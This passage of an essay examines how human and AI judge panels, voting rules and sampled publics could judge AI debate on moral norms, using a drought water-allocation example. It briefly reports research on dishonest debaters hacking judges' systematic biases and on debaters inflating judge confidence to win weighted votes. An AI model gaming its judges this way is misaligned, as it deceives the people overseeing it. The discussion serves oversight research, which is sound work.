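The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that three judges each have a 60% chance of being right, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Larger panels do better still, but only if each judge is more often right than wrong:

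| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 71.0% | about 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 29.0% | about 2% |

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions that a majority vote can make slightly good judgement very good and slightly bad judgement worse.

The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer. This is controversial for moral questions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that the theorem doesn't require moral realism. The correct answer can be a fact that people construct among themselves, as long as it doesn't depend on how the panel deliberates or votes. On most readings, (U) supplies such a fact, because seven panellists can't change what 102,300 people could accept. On McMahon's strong reading it doesn't, because the joint judgement of everyone affected is what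 makes a norm valid, so a panel has no correct answer to find until they have all judged.

The judges must also answer the same question. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann contrast asking British voters whether they prefer to stay in the European Union with asking whether membership is better for the country. If each panellist votes for the norm that suits them, the majority vote measures what most panellists want, and a larger panel only measures it more precisely. A panel along the river should probably answer two separate questions: "Could you accept this norm?" and "Could everyone affected accept it?" The fisher is the best authority on their own answer to the first question, but only the second has a single answer that a majority might find.

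Independence is harder to defend. Judges who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence, and on a debate panel they all read the same transcript. Suppose that two-thirds of debates are clear and each judge gets 80% of them right, while the other third are misleading and each judge gets 20% right. Each judge is still right 60% of the time. But extra judges make the majority more likely to be right in the clear debates and more likely to be wrong in the misleading ones, so a majority of three is now right 63.2% of the time, a majority of seven 65.6%, and no panel, however large, can do better than 66.7%.

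In AI debate, the debaters choose what the judges read, and training rewards them for whatever wins, so misleading evidence is less likely to be bad luck than it is in a court. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk but a larger one would not help if its members shared a bias. A jury of seven city residents would have this problem if they all gave too little thought to people across the border.

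On some questions these residents might even do worse than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply to this kind of worry that systematic incompetence is unstable, because anyone who discovers that they are usually wrong can reverse their judgements. A weather forecaster would soon discover this by comparing forecasts with the weather, but a city judge who keeps underestimating what fishers lose may never find out, because nobody has the correct answers to check those judgements against.

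Judges also differ in ability. If one judge is right 80% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a simple majority is right 74.4% of the time, so the best judge would do better alone. Weighting each vote by the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the judge's accuracy, gives the most accurate group decision. The 80% judge then gets a weight of 1.39 and each 60% judge 0.41, so the 80% judge would outweigh even three 60% judges. A fisher might be the 80% judge on whether a fishing village would survive, and a 60% judge on how much water a hospital needs.

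### When people judge together

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel in their October 2026 study with 507 human participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated factual claims about subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. Every participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate, and chose again. Some then discussed the question for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator. Others had a written discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers.

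| Arrangement | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Members of human discussion groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People discussing with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The improvements in the first three rows were statistically significant. The groups that later held a discussion also improved after reading the debate, but that improvement was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Discussion produced no reliable further improvement in either of the last two rows.

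Weighted voting produced the highest accuracy, but most of the 19.5-point gain seems to come from the debate itself. For the voting panels, the researchers reused answers from the single judges and the members of the discussion groups, who were individually right about 61% of the time after debate. A simple vote raised that by about one point and a weighted vote by about four. Three independent judges with 61% accuracy would have reached about 66% by simple majority, so the participants' mistakes probably overlapped, although the sample is too small to be sure.

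Weighting verdicts by confidence worked because confidence was a sign of accuracy. Participants who rated their confidence after the debate at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. On a moral question, confidence might instead reflect how much a person stands to lose or how little they have thought about other people. Debaters trained on weighted verdicts would also gain by making judges more confident, and in Recchia's experiment people became more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

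Discussion may still be useful despite these results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that deliberation helps mainly when people bring different information and perspectives. These participants were new to the subject, and most of what they knew probably came from the debate they had all just read. A fisher and a city resident would each know things that weren't in the transcript. Nobody has tested whether discussion helps in AI debate when judges bring such different knowledge.

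### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to panels of three or seven AI judges. They instructed each judge to begin with a true or a false belief about the subject, and split each panel so that the majority outnumbered the minority by one. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others mixed models from several companies and gave them different personal backgrounds.

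Voting by three copies of the same model raised accuracy after debate only from 50.5% to 53.8%, and weighted voting raised it from 52.5% to 55.3%. Either change could be due to chance, and panels of seven were not reliably better. When the researchers required three copies to discuss the question until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels in which the researchers had given most judges the true general belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

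In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. In the panels that didn't have to agree, minority judges who were right switched more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%), even though the judges who were right had reported more confidence.

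Mixed panels of seven did better. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority judges who were wrong adopted the majority's view more often (27.8%) than those who were right (11.1%). The panels mixed both models and backgrounds, so the researchers can't tell which caused the improvement. They also didn't test voting in mixed panels, so discussion may not be the best way to use that diversity.

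Seven AI judges may be little better than one, because their errors can be strongly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this correlation on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. On one test, it was between 0.94 and 0.97 for panels of Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for panels of MiniMax judges. By a standard formula for averages, seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04 independent judges, and seven with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.35. Panels drawn from several model families also fell short of what independence would predict, so mixing models doesn't guarantee independence.

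### Agreement under orders

Forcing a panel of AI judges to agree made it less accurate, but this does not count against Habermas's theory that agreement is the mark of a valid norm, because he means agreement reached freely. In a practical discourse, people seek agreement and may fail to reach it, and the rules exclude every persuasive influence except what Habermas calls the "unforced force of the better argument". The judges' instructions to finish with one answer gave them a reason to agree that had nothing to do with the subject.

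The conformity without forced consensus is more troubling for Habermas. Nobody ordered those judges to agree, yet many in the minority moved towards the majority, and they did so more often when they were right. If people do the same, a discussion can follow every rule that an observer could check and still produce agreement because one side had more members. Habermas could fairly reply that this was never a rational discourse, but then people can't recognise a norm as valid unless they know why everyone agreed to it.

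For each debate, Carro and colleagues compared panels that differed in the starting belief of a single judge, which was enough to turn the majority into a minority. Researchers could make a similar comparison with people by giving one panel two city residents and a fisher, and another two fishers and a city resident. If each panel settled on the norm that its majority had preferred at the start, the agreement would reflect which side had more members more than it reflected the reasons given. Researchers could also ask each member in private, a week later, whether they still accepted the norm and why.

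Legal theory offers a related reason to distrust unanimity. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan considers two ways a powerful actor could capture a court: forcing its members to agree, or packing it with supporters while the rest dissent on the record. Dewan argues that the best defence against forced agreement is to treat consensus as a sign of capture and refuse to convict on it. Not every unanimous panel is suspect, but if a panel that included a fisher was ordered to agree and unanimously approved norm A, the authority would learn less from that result than from a 6–1 vote with the fisher's objection attached.

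### Four rules for one panel

The rule for combining judges' views can determine which norm wins even when nobody changes their mind. For example, a panel might consist of two farmers, a fisher and four city residents, one of whom owns a hotel with a swimming pool. Only about one in fifty panels drawn at random from everyone affected would include a fisher.

The panel considers norm A (a third of the river for the city), norm B (a tenth, with compensation) and a new norm C, which is norm B plus a guaranteed flow to the sea large enough to keep the fishing grounds alive. All four city residents accept norm A, but the farmers and the fisher reject it because they would lose their livelihoods. The hotel owner rejects norms B and C because the pool would stay empty. The fisher rejects norm B because money won't save the village, but accepts norm C. Everyone else accepts both B and C.

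| Rule | Norm A | Norm B | Norm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Passes, 4–3 | Passes, 5–2 | Passes, 6–1 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | Fails, 240–285 | Passes, 350–190 | Passes, 420–90 |
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Veto for serious objections only | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Under majority rule, norm A passes even though it takes away three panellists' livelihoods. Each of them gets one vote, as does the hotel owner.

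The weighted vote uses invented confidence scores. The four city residents are 60% sure that norm A is acceptable, and the three opponents are 95% sure that it isn't, so the opponents win by 285 to 240. That seems the better result, but the rule is easy to exploit. Once panellists realise that confidence counts, they can all report 100%, and norm A passes by 400 to 300. Weights based on past accuracy would be harder to fake, but on moral questions nobody can calculate them.

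Unanimity comes closest to the wording of (U), since everyone has to accept the norm. But it lets the hotel owner block norm C for the sake of a pool, and (U) depends on what people could accept for good reasons, not on whether they happen to say yes. Unanimity also makes panels very cautious. If seven independent judges each accepted a valid norm 90% of the time and an invalid one 40% of the time, a majority would accept 99.7% of valid norms and 29.0% of invalid ones. If unanimity were required, the panel would accept only 0.2% of invalid norms, but also only 47.8% of valid ones.

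Requiring every judge's approval suits some tasks. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examined panels of AI judges that accept computer-generated database code only when every judge approves. If such a panel rejects good code, someone can ask for another version, but a panel that rejects every norm for droughts leaves people without one during a drought.

A unanimity rule can also lead sensible people to hide their doubts. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the general problem with the example of a jury of 11 that decides by majority. A juror's vote changes the outcome only when the other ten are split five to five, so a juror who cares only about the right verdict should vote as if that had happened, even if this means voting against their own evidence. Under unanimity, a vote to accept changes the outcome only when everyone else has accepted. A doubtful judge on a panel of seven might infer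 that the other six have seen something reassuring, and accept too. This reasoning has some force when the judges are all trying to answer one factual question, but much less when the panel asks the fisher what the fisher could live with, because the other six don't know that better than the fisher does.

Allowing a veto only for serious objections gives the most attractive result here, but somebody has to decide which objections are serious. As in the debate about (U), the objector could state a reason and the other panel members could say whether they recognise it as a good one, even if they vote for the norm. A city resident might say, "I would accept norm B, but I can see why losing the village is a good reason to refuse it." If at least half of the other members said the same, the objection would stand. The hotel owner's objection about the pool would probably fail this test.

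The rule is still open to abuse. Four of the seven panellists live in the city and could agree that no fisher's objection is serious. The rule also works least well when a minority's values are hardest for outsiders to understand. If the river mattered to the fishers for religious reasons, the other panellists might respect their sincerity and still not see why those reasons should keep a city from getting drinking water. Requiring written reasons for dismissing an objection would help somewhat, because an outside reviewer could then check whether the panel had understood it.

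Reasons can also show how to revise a norm to win over its opponents, which a vote count can't. Norm C exists only because the fisher explained what was wrong with norm B. If the training data recorded only norm B's 5–2 victory, no debater would learn that guaranteeing a flow to the sea would have won over one of the two opponents.

### When the disagreement lasts

Suppose the drought becomes so severe that the authority can't guarantee the flow to the sea without leaving parts of the city short of drinking water. The city then has a serious objection to norm C, and the fisher still has one to norm B. People may look for a norm D and not find one. In that case no norm is valid under (U), at least for now. The debate still produces a winner, because the rules make one system's loss the other's gain. If the training data keeps only the majority's choice, the winner gets the same reward for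 a 4–3 verdict as for a 7–0 verdict.

The obvious change is to allow ties. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* allows them and says they should be common, because if honesty is the winning strategy, a debater who disagrees with a true answer will lose, so strong debaters will tend to give the same answer. That kind of tie means the question is settled, but a tie between norm B and norm C would mean it is still unresolved. If both kinds of tie give the debaters equal rewards, a system can't learn the difference, so developers would need separate labels for "both answers are right" and "neither answer is acceptable to everyone".

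A debater could also argue openly that no norm passes. In the notation of the debate about (U), the claim would be:

∀n ∃(p, o) ∀a : H(n, p, o, a) = no

In words, for every norm n, some party p has an objection o that no answer a can meet. The opponent could refute this by proposing a norm for which every objection can be met. This version gives the opponent a reason to search for norm D and doesn't reward either side for pretending to have found it.

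The claim is close to the justified admission of ignorance that Irving and colleagues want judges to reward. In the vacation debate, one system might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat this argument, the other would have to find an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues admit that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but might not notice when a debater should have pleaded ignorance and its opponent failed to show this. Moral disagreement also differs from ignorance, because the city and the fishers could know every relevant fact about the river and one another and still disagree about whose loss should count for more.

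For such cases, Irving and Askell hope that doing nothing, or delaying while people deliberate further, is usually a safe fallback. One exception they give is a car whose brakes fail, since the driver must quickly steer left or right around an obstacle. But they think that in the long run inaction, though perhaps not the best choice, will usually be safe because it matches a world without powerful AI.

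A drought is much more like the car. If the authority does nothing, the fishers keep their water and some city residents go short. Inaction affects the same people as the diversion, but different people lose, and the thirsty residents might have good reason to reject the norm "leave the river as it is unless everyone agrees". That norm also gives those who benefit from the present arrangement an incentive to prolong the disagreement. Before a system recommends waiting, it should work out what waiting would do to each group, just as it would for norm A.

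Irving and Askell's other suggestion, to choose an action that is reasonable on every view, works better. The city could repair leaks, close swimming pools and bring in drinking water by lorry while the argument continues. These measures might not be enough, but they would leave less of the decision in dispute.

Developers can also preserve disagreement in the training data. They could train a judge model on the 5–2 vote for norm B and the two opponents' reasons, rather than only on the fact that B won. The model's output could then show the authority that panels usually split on norm B, and why. This builds on the method by which Siththaranjan and colleagues learned a range of scores for each response, but it depends on having judges who disagree. A panel of similar AI judges could easily agree on a norm that divides people. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) describes a comparison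 of chatbot responses in which twelve AI judges agreed with one another far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve preferred the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. One person's vote is a noisy measure of what people think, but this figure is low enough that a unanimous AI panel is poor evidence that a norm is uncontroversial.

None of these methods settles what the authority should do once repairs and delay are no longer possible. Habermas never expected moral agreement to settle every political question, and he accepts compromise where people find no norm that serves everyone's interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his principle of democracy requires that a law be able to win the assent of all citizens in a legally organised process of discussion, which can include fair compromises as well as moral argument. The people along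 the river could therefore each accept a compromise on water for their own reasons, without agreeing that it is morally ideal.

Habermas also accepts majority votes, which *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) treats as pauses in a continuing argument. The losers don't have to concede that they were wrong. They can accept the result for now because they may still persuade enough people to reverse it. But they have little to reopen if the verdict exists only in a model's parameters. Applying Habermas's view to an AI system would therefore mean giving each contested norm an expiry date, keeping the minority's reasons, and retraining or correcting the system when a later vote goes the other way.

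Even with those safeguards, majority rule works badly in the case of the farmers and fishers. To win a vote of all 102,300 people, the 300 fishers would have to persuade 50,851 others, most of whom need the water themselves. A majority could reasonably choose between two norms that nobody seriously objects to, such as a ban on filling pools or a steep charge for it, but it has a much weaker claim to decide whether the fishing villages survive.

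That leaves compromise, but the fishers start with little bargaining power because they can't withhold anything the city needs. The city has no reason to finish the talks if it can keep taking water in the meantime, and the fishers have no reason to if the city can take none. An interim arrangement that burdens both sides, such as strict rationing in the city and a reduced flow to the fishing grounds, would give both a reason to keep negotiating.

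## Can a sample of the public stand in for everyone affected?

The seven-member panel that approved norm C included two farmers and a fisher only because the example was written that way. A real water authority could easily choose a panel that would approve whatever the authority already wanted. To avoid this, it might draw the members by lot from everyone affected, much as courts draw jurors. Political theorists call such a group a mini-public if its members also get time to learn about the question and discuss it. A lottery gives each person the same chance of a seat, but there are so few fishers that most panels would have none.

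### The odds of drawing a fisher

A person drawn at random has a 300 in 102,300 chance of being a fisher, or about 0.3%. The chance that a panel of 12 has no fisher is (102,000 ÷ 102,300)<sup>12</sup>, or 96.5%, so only 3.5% of such panels include one. Larger samples do better:

| Size of sample | At least one farmer | At least one fisher | Average number of fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
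| 100 | 86% | 25% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 2.9 |

Even a sample of 1,000 people would include only about three fishers, too few to learn much from. If 40% of fishers reject norm B, as in the earlier table of invented figures, three fishers drawn at random would all accept it about 22% of the time. The authority might then conclude that fishers had no objection.

(U) makes the problem worse, because it protects individuals as well as groups. A sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including someone with a particular objection if 300 people share it, a 25% chance if 30 do, and a 1% chance if only one person does. So a sample that reliably finds common objections will probably miss rare ones, however serious they are.

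All these figures assume that the fishers are eligible for the lottery. If the authority draws names from its own country's electoral roll, no sample, however large, will include a fisher from across the border.

### Extra seats for small groups

The usual remedy is oversampling, which gives a small group more seats than its share of the population would. The authority could draw four city residents, four farmers and four fishers. Each fisher would then have a 1 in 75 chance of a seat, compared with 1 in 25,000 for a city resident, so a fisher would be 333 times as likely to serve.

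This gives up equal weight. If the four city residents accept norm A and the other eight members reject it, the norm fails by 8 votes to 4, although those eight come from groups that make up 2% of the population. Pollsters would correct for this by weighting each answer by the number of people it stands for, which is 25,000 for a city resident, 500 for a farmer and 75 for a fisher. Norm A then wins by 100,000 to 2,300, and the fishers' extra seats give them no extra voting power.

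Four fishers can still explain what the river means to them, and the other members can question them. In a larger survey, oversampling the fishers also gives a better estimate of their views. If the authority interviewed 100 of the 300 fishers and 60% accepted norm B, the true figure for all 300 would probably be within about eight percentage points of that.

Whether unequal weight is a problem depends on how the authority uses the answers. In a vote, unequal weight needs a justification, perhaps that people with more at stake should have more say. (U) doesn't count votes, so hearing from extra fishers doesn't reduce anyone else's influence, and an objection is no stronger because four people on the panel share it. The authority could therefore oversample when it looks for objections and restore equal weights if it later must hold a vote.

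Someone also has to decide which groups get extra seats. Patients who use a lot of water for home dialysis have a strong claim, but hotel owners think they do too. An official who wanted norm A to pass could influence the result just by choosing the groups.

### Four jobs for a sample

A sampled public could enter AI debate at four places:

1. **Judging debates.** Members read debates about drought norms and decide who won.
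2. **Writing the judge's instructions.** Members agree on principles, and an AI judge applies them.
3. **Supplying data for a judge model.** Members judge or rate some material, and a model learns to predict their answers.
4. **Reviewing the results.** Members examine what the trained system recommends and object if they find it unacceptable.

Judging debates is the most direct role and takes the most human labor. If 1,000 people each judged 20 debates in panels of seven, they would decide fewer than 3,000 debates, and training may need hundreds of thousands. People already judge debates in experiments, but those debates are about factual questions. The main trials with sampled publics were in other areas of AI development and mostly involved the other three roles.

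### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

The best-documented trial of public instructions used constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model's role is much like that of an AI judge following instructions. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to write the constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial.

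The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, excluding anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or hateful statements, which left 275.

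They chose among these with a measure called group-aware consensus. Software grouped participants who voted alike and found two groups. A statement's score is the proportion of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the proportion of the other that agrees. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement that one group supports and the other rejects scores low even if the first group is much larger.

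This rule would help the fishers if the software recognised them as a group. With the invented acceptance rates for city residents, farmers and fishers, norm A scores 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.01, and norm B scores 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.25, though neither would get into the constitution. But the software finds groups from voting patterns, and it probably wouldn't treat three fishers in a sample of 1,000 as a separate group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the trial as a kind of majority rule. This is a little harsh, since the method requires support from both groups, but it fairly describes what would happen to a minority too small for the software to detect.

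Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one written by Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it gave scientists' reasons for thinking the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

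The two models did equally well in tests of mathematics and language, and people who compared them noticed little difference in helpfulness. Neither model leaned further than the other toward one side of American politics. The researchers could not directly measure whether a model followed its constitution, so they could show only that its behaviour had changed in a way that fitted the text.

Two features of the trial limit what the water authority can learn from it. Participants voted and wrote statements but didn't discuss them with one another. Each principle also entered the constitution separately, which left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Most participants could agree that a chatbot should be respectful, but in a severe drought the hard part is choosing between principles that everyone accepts.

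Anthropic took one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, into the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude models should behave. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that the new document neither mentions the public trial nor uses its lessons. The company did consult outside experts in law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. It has also held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first round. These conversations may bring in moral ideas that a survey of Americans would miss, but the participants are not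 a sample of any population, and the company decides what to do with their input.

### OpenAI's move from grants to crowd-written criteria

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, which makes it hard to establish once and for all what the public thinks.

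One team repeatedly met the fishers' problem. Each of its sessions included a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions. Because they were so few, majority voting kept producing results they strongly opposed. The team also looked for policies with support across party lines, and every guideline from its US sessions, even on vaccines, won over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. That is a real achievement, but it is weak evidence of what a small group spread across all three would accept.

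OpenAI then formed its own team for this work. In 2025 it gave about 1,000 people in 19 countries a set of prompts on sensitive subjects and asked them to rank four possible chatbot responses to each. An AI model ranked the same responses using the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and the company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

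The same participants also supplied data much like what a judge model would need. They rated criteria for a good response to each prompt from −10 (avoid) to +10 (include), and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts, along with two ways to score responses with them.

The two scores treat minorities very differently. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If a fisher wrote "say what happens to people downstream" and was the only person to rate it, at 10, it would get a weight of 10. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average would get the same weight, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. One person with a strong view can have as much influence as 16 people with a mild one, although anyone who realised this could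 rate everything at 10. The short version keeps at most four highly rated criteria that don't conflict, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the participants' dominant views.

They tested both scores on 982 people, some of whom had not taken part before. When two responses had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's overall order of preference about 75% of the time. So this kind of data predicts a crowd's ranking better than one person's, but a debate about (U) needs a judge model that can predict whether one particular fisher would accept an answer. OpenAI says it is investing in collective alignment as one way to gather public feedback.

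### The Habermas Machine

The tool that Habermas objected to makes predictions about individuals. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 UK residents, most of whom they recruited through an online research platform. They worked mainly in groups of about five, which discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

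1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice election among the predicted votes selects the best ones.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants vote again.

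The model in step 3 is close to H<sub>p</sub>, the judgement of the affected person in the debate about (U), because it uses what a person has written to estimate what that person would accept. Tessler and colleagues trained it on participants' own rankings, so in this case members of the public did supply the data for a judge model, although most of them were a convenience sample.

Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time over one written by a human mediator, who was an ordinary participant with brief training. Discussion through the system also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share of groups where everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when people only read one another's opinions.

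In the groups that disagreed, 29% of people were in the minority. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the criticisms. But people's own views moved more often towards the majority. A fisher in such a group might see their objection in the final text and still find that more people favoured the diversion than before.

A high rating for a statement also doesn't show that the rater accepts a norm. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement because it reports a disagreement fairly. A fisher could approve of the sentence "most of us want the water, but the fishers would lose their living" without accepting that the city may take the water.

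Critics also object to the system's aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because Habermas didn't think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. But Habermas did think that people who argue seriously hope to agree, which complicates the objection. The objection is strongest against step 3, where the system selects wording because it predicts people will approve of it. People may approve for good reasons, or because the wording is vague enough for everyone to read in their own way.

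*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take more time than most people can spare. This would make it easy to include all 300 fishers, but they wouldn't hear one another speak, and Habermas holds that nobody can say "yes" or "no" for someone else.

### Deliberative forums

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab puts more time into discussion. In its method, Deliberative Polling, organizers survey a sample of the public, give its members balanced information, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group that doesn't take part helps show which changes of opinion come from deliberation.

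*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a forum about generative AI that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta. According to Tech Policy Press, two such forums brought together 1,500 people from six countries, who were open to various uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed. A later forum on AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, had 503 participants from the United States and India. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere were among the companies involved (*Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents*, 2026). The lab has also used the method on legislation. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in a Colorado law on automated decisions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation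 on AI Policies*).

These forums come closer to Habermas's practical discourse than the other trials, because the participants talk to one another and can change their minds for reasons they hear. But they produce advice for companies and lawmakers, not training data, so their effect on any particular model is hard to trace. They would be well suited to reviewing the results of AI debate. A forum could examine a hundred of the system's recommendations on water, including some that favour the city, and ask the developers to explain the ones it rejected.

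In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. They would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. The proposal raises the question of why anyone outside the council should accept its choice.

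### Fishkin and Lafont

The political scientist James Fishkin, who devised Deliberative Polling, has the best-known answer. Most people don't have the time or much reason to study water policy, so an ordinary poll records opinions they have hardly thought about. If a random sample studies the subject and discusses it under fair conditions, its conclusions show what the whole public would think if everyone could do the same. The authority can't organize a weekend of discussion for 102,300 people, but it can organize one for 300 of them and treat the result as an estimate.

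Fishkin acknowledges that sampling involves a trade-off, which he describes as a "trilemma" between political equality, mass participation and thoughtful deliberation. A referendum achieves the first two, while a deliberative poll gives up mass participation to get the other two. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use the trilemma to assess their own AI mediation system. They hope AI mediation could eventually let very large groups deliberate, though their experiments used small ones.

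The estimate depends on who is in the sample, and people can decline to take part. *Collective Constitutional AI* excluded people unfamiliar with the technology, and some of the teams OpenAI funded found that online recruits were unusually optimistic about AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A forum on whether to trust an AI system's advice about the river could therefore lose many of the people most likely to distrust that advice.

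Cristina Lafont objects even to a perfectly representative sample. A mini-public resembles the population when it first meets, but its members then learn and argue, which is meant to lead them to think differently from everyone else. If the authority adopts the mini-public's conclusion, it asks people who haven't heard the arguments to obey a judgement that they don't share and have had no chance to examine. Lafont calls this blind deference and thinks it is incompatible with the democratic ideal of self-government.

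A numerical example supports Lafont's view. Suppose half of a sample of 1,000 people accept norm C at first, 70% accept it after deliberating, and nobody switches from accepting it to opposing it. Then 200 of the 500 initial opponents, or 40%, changed their minds. An opponent outside the sample should conclude that they probably would not have changed theirs. The sample can therefore show what most of the public would think, as Fishkin says, without showing this opponent that they would agree.

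For their 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people to match the UK population and had them discuss nine political questions in small groups over three weeks. On five questions, there was some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, for example, but opinions on Brexit didn't move. When separate groups converge, outsiders have some reason to believe that the result came from the arguments rather than from who took part. But such a sample can still leave out people who are affected, as it did on the asylum question, where the people hoping to enter the country weren't among the UK residents who discussed it.

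Fishkin's defenders can reply that everyone defers to others on most subjects, as patients do to doctors and voters do to parliaments. Deferring to a mini-public may even be safer, since its members aren't seeking election or selling anything. But patients can change doctors and voters can remove a government, whereas nobody can vote out a panel that has already disbanded. Better training for the panel doesn't answer Lafont's objection either, because after three months of study and two years in office, the members of Frazier's council would know far more about AI than other Americans and so resemble them less.

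Lafont would keep mini-publics but use them to start a wider public argument rather than settle it, for instance by showing that informed people reject a policy the public has accepted without much thought. Before adopting a norm, the authority could follow this advice by publishing the panel's objections and reasons and letting anyone add to them.

An open process of this kind can work, but it may be slow. When US officials changed the rules for allocating donated kidneys, they invited everyone affected to give their views. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that patients and doctors widely praised the new rules, which took 20 years to agree on. The authority can't wait that long for a drought norm, so it might have to adopt one provisionally on a panel's advice and let the debate continue.

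### "Would accept" and "could agree"

A deliberative poll estimates what people *would* accept after a few days of discussion. Even if Fishkin is right about that, (D) is a different test because it depends on what everyone affected *could* agree to.

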